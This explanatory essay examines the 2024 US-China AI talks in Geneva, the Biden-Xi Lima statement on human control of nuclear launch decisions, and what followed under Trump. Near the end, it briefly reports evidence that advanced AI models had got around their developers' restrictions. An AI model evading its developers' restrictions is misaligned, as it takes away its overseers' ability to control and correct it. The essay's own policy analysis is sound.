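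The article does not identify the four, but they give an American account of American hopes and a Chinese refusal. They also spoke just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when an explanation of why the first attempt had failed was useful. Their claims about export controls are still credible, because China's summary confirms that its delegation objected to American restrictions. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) adds that the Chinese proposed joint research projects on AI, which the United States was unlikely to accept while it was trying to slow Chinese AI down.

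There is less agreement about how sincere the Chinese were. Sullivan thought that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, believed the two countries had to cooperate on AI, but felt less urgency than the Americans and expected the process to take years. Remler, who was in the room, doubts that China was as ignorant of the risks as its delegation made out. He notes that Chinese engineers follow American AI closely. If he is right, China may have feigned indifference so that it could seek concessions in return for cooperating.

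Military AI was more likely one of several subjects at the meeting than its main focus. Brookings says that the meeting "focused on AI military applications", which, if correct, would greatly strengthen the case for calling it arms control. But that description is hard to reconcile with either government's summary, the absence of the defense ministries, or the attendees' memory of a quarrel about chips.

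### Does the label fit?

The Geneva talks had some features of arms control. The participants were rival nuclear powers, they met as governments, and at least part of the conversation concerned a way nuclear weapons might be used by mistake. The talks lacked the central feature, an agreed limit, but arms control negotiators can talk for years without agreeing on anything. More importantly, the evidence indicates that nobody came to negotiate a limit. Washington had announced an exchange of views and said its own policies were not open to negotiation.

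If the chip controls were arms control, as the "second agenda" of 2023 implies, then the Chinese delegation tried to negotiate about arms control in Geneva and the Americans refused. The *Times* could call the controls arms control or call Geneva an American attempt to begin it, but the two descriptions are hard to reconcile.

The best argument for calling the talks arms control is that arms control for AI has to start with something like Geneva. Cleobury (2023), in *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI*, considers a comprehensive binding agreement unlikely and expects any new multilateral one to take a long time. In the meantime, he wants the major powers to declare, separately or together, that humans will remain responsible for decisions, and the UN Security Council to endorse these declarations. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, also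 recommend early steps to give later agreements a better chance, because AI has characteristics that make arms control difficult. The US and China had never discussed AI officially, so they could not have gone straight to a joint declaration. Each first had to find out what the other meant by risk. Six months after Geneva, their presidents made a statement about AI and nuclear weapons.

This is a good argument for holding the talks, but a weaker one for calling them arms control. By the same reasoning, almost any cordial meeting between rivals could count as arms control if an agreement followed. It is also unclear how much the Geneva talks contributed to the later statement, because Dean's bureau was pursuing the same goal separately. "Risk talks" would have been a more accurate name. The *Times* qualified its description with "tentative" and "what amounts to", but a reader who remembered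 only "arms control" would have expected a negotiation that neither government had planned.

### No second round

In August 2024 Sullivan went to Beijing for two days of talks with Wang Yi that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described as candid, substantive and constructive. They agreed to hold a second round of the AI dialogue "at an appropriate time", according to China Daily. The second round did not take place before Biden left office. RSIS had warned in May that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue them, but found that they were not very interested and preferred to leave AI alone. For the next year or more, according to Geopolitechs, AI negotiations between the two countries were mostly about chips and computing power.

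Officials met again to discuss AI in September 2026, as part of a round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the "first dialogue" on AI under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

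## The Lima statement and what human control covers

The commitment Biden and Xi made in Lima began as a sentence in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government's main statement of nuclear policy. In 2021 Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested that the United States promise not to let AI make nuclear decisions. A government commission led by Eric Schmidt, for which McGuire had worked, had recommended something similar that year. McGuire recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people at the Pentagon found the idea "weird" and asked why anyone would want to do such a thing. He thinks they let the sentence in largely because they had more pressing things to argue about.

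In that review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the rule from the order itself to the work that shapes it. Britain and France made much the same promise later that year in a UN working paper they submitted with the United States. Shanahan points out that the paper did not mention AI.

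Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at Biden's National Security Council, says Washington then spent a couple of years trying to get a similar statement from China.

### From Geneva to Lima

In June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, who had helped lead the American delegation in Geneva a month earlier, told a conference that autonomous systems should not get "near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and that every country should agree to this. According to The Washington Times (2024), he also disclosed that China had rejected such limits in Geneva. The newspaper paraphrased him on that point, so it is unclear whether the Chinese had refused outright or merely avoided committing. Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, was more hopeful at the same event. He thought China would resist any talk of limiting its arsenal but might discuss AI.

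On 24 October 2024 Biden turned Washington's own promise into an instruction to government agencies by issuing a national security memorandum on AI, along with a framework of rules for carrying it out. According to Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, the framework contains the nuclear rule, which forbids agencies to use AI to remove the human in the loop and repeats the 2022 language about informing and executing the president's decisions. Agencies can seek waivers from many of the framework's other requirements, but not from this one. Breaking Defense (2024) called the nuclear rule one of the few blanket bans in a policy that mostly allows AI as long as agencies follow a long checklist.

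Sanger covered the memorandum for the *Times* under a headline about "guardrails". The blog post *Contrasting headlines on AI* (2024) pointed out that the Washington Post's headline on the same news was about the White House ordering the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to use more AI. Both headlines were accurate. Jake Sullivan introduced the memorandum by saying that the United States had to deploy AI for national security faster than its rivals. Sanger noticed that most of the memorandum's deadlines would fall after Biden left office, so the next administration might ignore them. He was also intrigued that the government would now protect private companies' AI advances from foreign spies, much as it had once protected early nuclear weapons.

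The *Times* covered Lima three weeks later. World Politics Review credited the newspaper but did not name the reporter, so it is unclear whether Sanger wrote about the meeting. The official record is detailed enough to describe the meeting without his reporting.

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...". The English version of China's main readout has the same words, except that the presidents "stressed" the need. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints the two side by side. A longer account by the spokesperson of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), uses "affirmed", as the American text does. The original Chinese,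 in a report by the Xinhua journalists Han and Yang, means roughly that the decision to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control, and it comes at the end of a sentence about AI. The differences are trivial, and both governments clearly endorsed the commitment in public.

None of these versions mentions AI in the nuclear clause itself. Only a short English item, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), adds "instead of AI". Read literally, the commitment also rules out an automatic trigger that doesn't use AI.

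The White House reported a second commitment, to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese spokesperson's overview also includes it, but China's main readout omits it. Perhaps the drafters were only saving space, since the overview is also an official document.

Sullivan explained the statement to reporters that day in a briefing that the White House published. When one reporter asked how imminent the threat was, he said he did not think anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He worried about the longer term, when two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. Another reporter said that China had recently refused to sign a document from a conference in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan said he could not speak for China's decision-making.

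### What kind of commitment it is

Sullivan called the statement an agreement and said the American readout would present it as one, but the White House wrote only that the leaders "affirmed the need". Vaddi, who had worked for the same administration, says "I wouldn't call it an agreement", though he counts it as a win by the standards of US-China arms control that the same sentence appeared in two readouts. Liang describes Lima as renewing a commitment to the human-in-the-loop principle. But neither government used that phrase, and Sullivan said the two countries had never made such a statement before.

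RSIS calls the Lima statement a political declaration rather than a legally binding treaty. Neither country has to report anything or admit inspectors, and neither would face a set penalty for breaking the commitment. Compliance would also be very hard to verify, because a satellite that can photograph a new missile silo cannot show whether a computer inside a command bunker is authorized to fire. Vaddi says making the commitment real would require each country to learn how the other's military is adopting AI, which both keep secret.

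### Three uses of AI

The Lima statement clearly rules out letting a computer detect an attack and fire a nuclear weapon without human approval, at least when that weapon is the first of the war.

The Lima statement refers to "the decision", which could mean only the first order to use nuclear weapons or every later use as well. Vaddi imagines a president approving an attack plan, but not each strike, and leaving autonomous weapons already near their targets to carry it out. No American nuclear weapon works this way, but he thinks people might see the benefits in thirty years. McGuire insists on human control of the first order, but assumes that once nuclear weapons were flying, AI would make many decisions, possibly including whether to launch more.

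Ford (2026), who oversaw arms control at the State Department in 2020, reads the commitment more strictly in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*. He sees some logic in fully autonomous nuclear warfare once an all-out war has started and the only aim is to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons quickly, but he concedes that this would hardly be consistent with what Biden and Xi said. Congress seems to take a similar view of American weapons. According to Vaddi, a defense authorization act refers to "positive human actions" in carrying out nuclear decisions, which he takes to include actions by any commander who receives delegated authority.

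If software recommends a strike to a president who has six minutes to decide, and the president does nothing except agree, the Lima statement still allows the strike because a human made the decision.

Ford thinks such software might well be an improvement. As he understands it, a president facing an attack today would choose from a limited menu of prepared options. If the president wanted to spare some targets, the staff would have little time to design an alternative. Software might produce one and estimate the civilian deaths within the few minutes available. Ford argues that the software should be compared with how decisions would be made in those few minutes now, since a president under attack will never have days to think and a room full of experts.

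His own examples from conventional war are less comforting. Israeli officers in Gaza reportedly acted as a "rubber stamp" for targets chosen by a program called Lavender. Users of Project Maven, the Pentagon's target-identification program, reportedly clicked "Accept. Accept. Accept." Maven is said to let one person sign off on 80 targets an hour instead of 30. Ford says he cannot judge these reports from the outside. They may also be a poor guide to how presidents would act, since a president would face such a decision once in a lifetime, not work through a queue. But a president who believes that missiles are on the way may feel unable to set aside a recommendation he doubts, whereas a targeting officer can skip one and go on to the next.

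In the third case, the software sorts satellite and radar data and picks out the signals that duty officers should treat as a possible attack, but it makes no recommendations. The Lima statement does not cover this use, because the president still decides, using whatever information the software passes on.

The American pledge of 2022 does cover missile warnings, since they are surely critical to informing the president. It therefore requires a person in the loop. But nobody can look at every signal, and the pledge doesn't specify what that person has to do. Officers exposed the false alarm of November 1979 by checking separate sensor data, which they could not have done if one program had already merged it all.

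McGuire strongly favors using AI here. He says people sometimes misstate the policy as "no AI in NC3", which he calls "profoundly wrong", because he expects AI to be hugely beneficial in early warning. RSIS sees the same benefit but worries more about mistakes, because NC3 is so secret that developers have little data to train AI on.

It is unclear how far AI has entered nuclear command systems. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. He must have meant "directly" narrowly, because he also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, telling senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". In 2026 Vaddi described AI as "slowly crawling" into the systems that support nuclear decisions.

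Shanahan is at least as concerned about AI used well outside NC3. An analyst might use a language model to answer an ordinary intelligence question, and the answer might end up in an assessment that reaches the president without its readers knowing that AI was involved. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options. Biden's framework partly addressed this by allowing intelligence reports that relied solely on AI only if readers got a sufficient warning. Such a warning could easily get lost when one report is summarized in another.

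Ford worries more about conventional war than about nuclear command and control. An AI system picking targets for a conventional campaign might choose a command post that also controls nuclear forces. The other country might then conclude that a nuclear attack had begun, or that it had to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them. Humans on both sides would control the nuclear decision throughout. Only the second Lima commitment, about prudence with military AI, applies to this danger, and it is too vague to forbid anything specific.

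### Was it worth having?

The Lima statement therefore prohibits the use of AI that governments want least. Ford calls the prohibition "low-hanging fruit" because the power to start a nuclear war is the last thing a leader would give to a computer. McGuire's view supports Ford's. He argues that keeping the decision with the president means a few very stressful minutes, while removing the president would add a lot of risk for little gain.

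China apparently turned the promise down in Geneva, and Washington had dropped it from its own 2023 declaration on military AI to avoid putting off other countries, which is odd if the promise was so easy to make. China may have been holding out for something, or may have disliked signing American texts. Leaders can also have reasons to automate. McGuire thinks Moscow built the Perimeter system because it did not trust its own people to carry out a launch order. A government that came to share that fear, or to trust machines more than people, might be tempted too. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, would already choose a self-driving taxi over an average human driver, and he expects AI to overtake people at much intelligence work within five or ten years. So it makes sense to agree on the rule before any government has a strong reason to break it.

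Sullivan defended the statement by saying that countries have to start somewhere, with basic principles, and build from there. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made such a statement before, and McGuire says that Beijing is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy, so the Lima statement was a real diplomatic achievement. It was a first step only if others follow, and Sullivan declined to predict that any would. A year later, RSIS thought that further progress was unlikely in the short term and that it was unrealistic to expect the two countries to limit AI in NC3, where the second and third cases arise.

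There is also a school of thought that regards any such deal with Beijing as a mistake. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, do not discuss Lima, but their argument is broad enough to cover it. They believe China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, while American law would make the United States comply. Inspectors could not catch the cheating, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon. (They disclose that an AI model largely wrote the section containing this point.)

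This is a weak objection to Lima, though they may be right about limits on AI in general. The United States gave up only what it had already renounced in 2022, so any disadvantage from Chinese cheating is one it had already accepted. It is also hard to see what Xi would gain by cheating, since he would have to give a machine his most important power after spending years concentrating power in his own hands. The objection would be much stronger against a ban on AI in early warning, because a country that obeyed the ban might detect an attack later than one that secretly ignored it.

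### What happened under Trump

A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the commitment. "No, obviously not," he replied. Trump later decided not to produce a Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which the American pledge had first appeared. RSIS found no mention of AI in nuclear decisions in the AI plans that the American and Chinese governments published in July 2025. It wondered whether the governments had overlooked the subject or were keeping their options open.

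The United States still kept its rule. In 2026 the Pentagon was in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic that involved autonomous weapons. Vaddi says a Pentagon spokesman stated during the dispute that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that nobody was considering a change. Congress had also restated the principle, while encouraging the military to use AI to combine data from sensors and intelligence. These were American statements about American policy, so they do not show whether China still stood by the Lima statement.

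The administration also became more cautious about AI in general. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* attributes this partly to evidence that advanced models had got around their developers' restrictions. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new AI dialogue with the United States. Officials held the first session in September, the same month Trump and Xi agreed to set up their AI safety channel.

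The channel lets the two governments discuss nuclear command and control, but opening it did not by itself renew the Lima statement, and it is unclear whether Trump has ever joined Xi in repeating it. The lack of a clear renewal matters less for the United States, because its own rule is older and stricter than anything Biden and Xi said together. For China, the Lima statement is the main public commitment, and Xi, who made it, is still in power.
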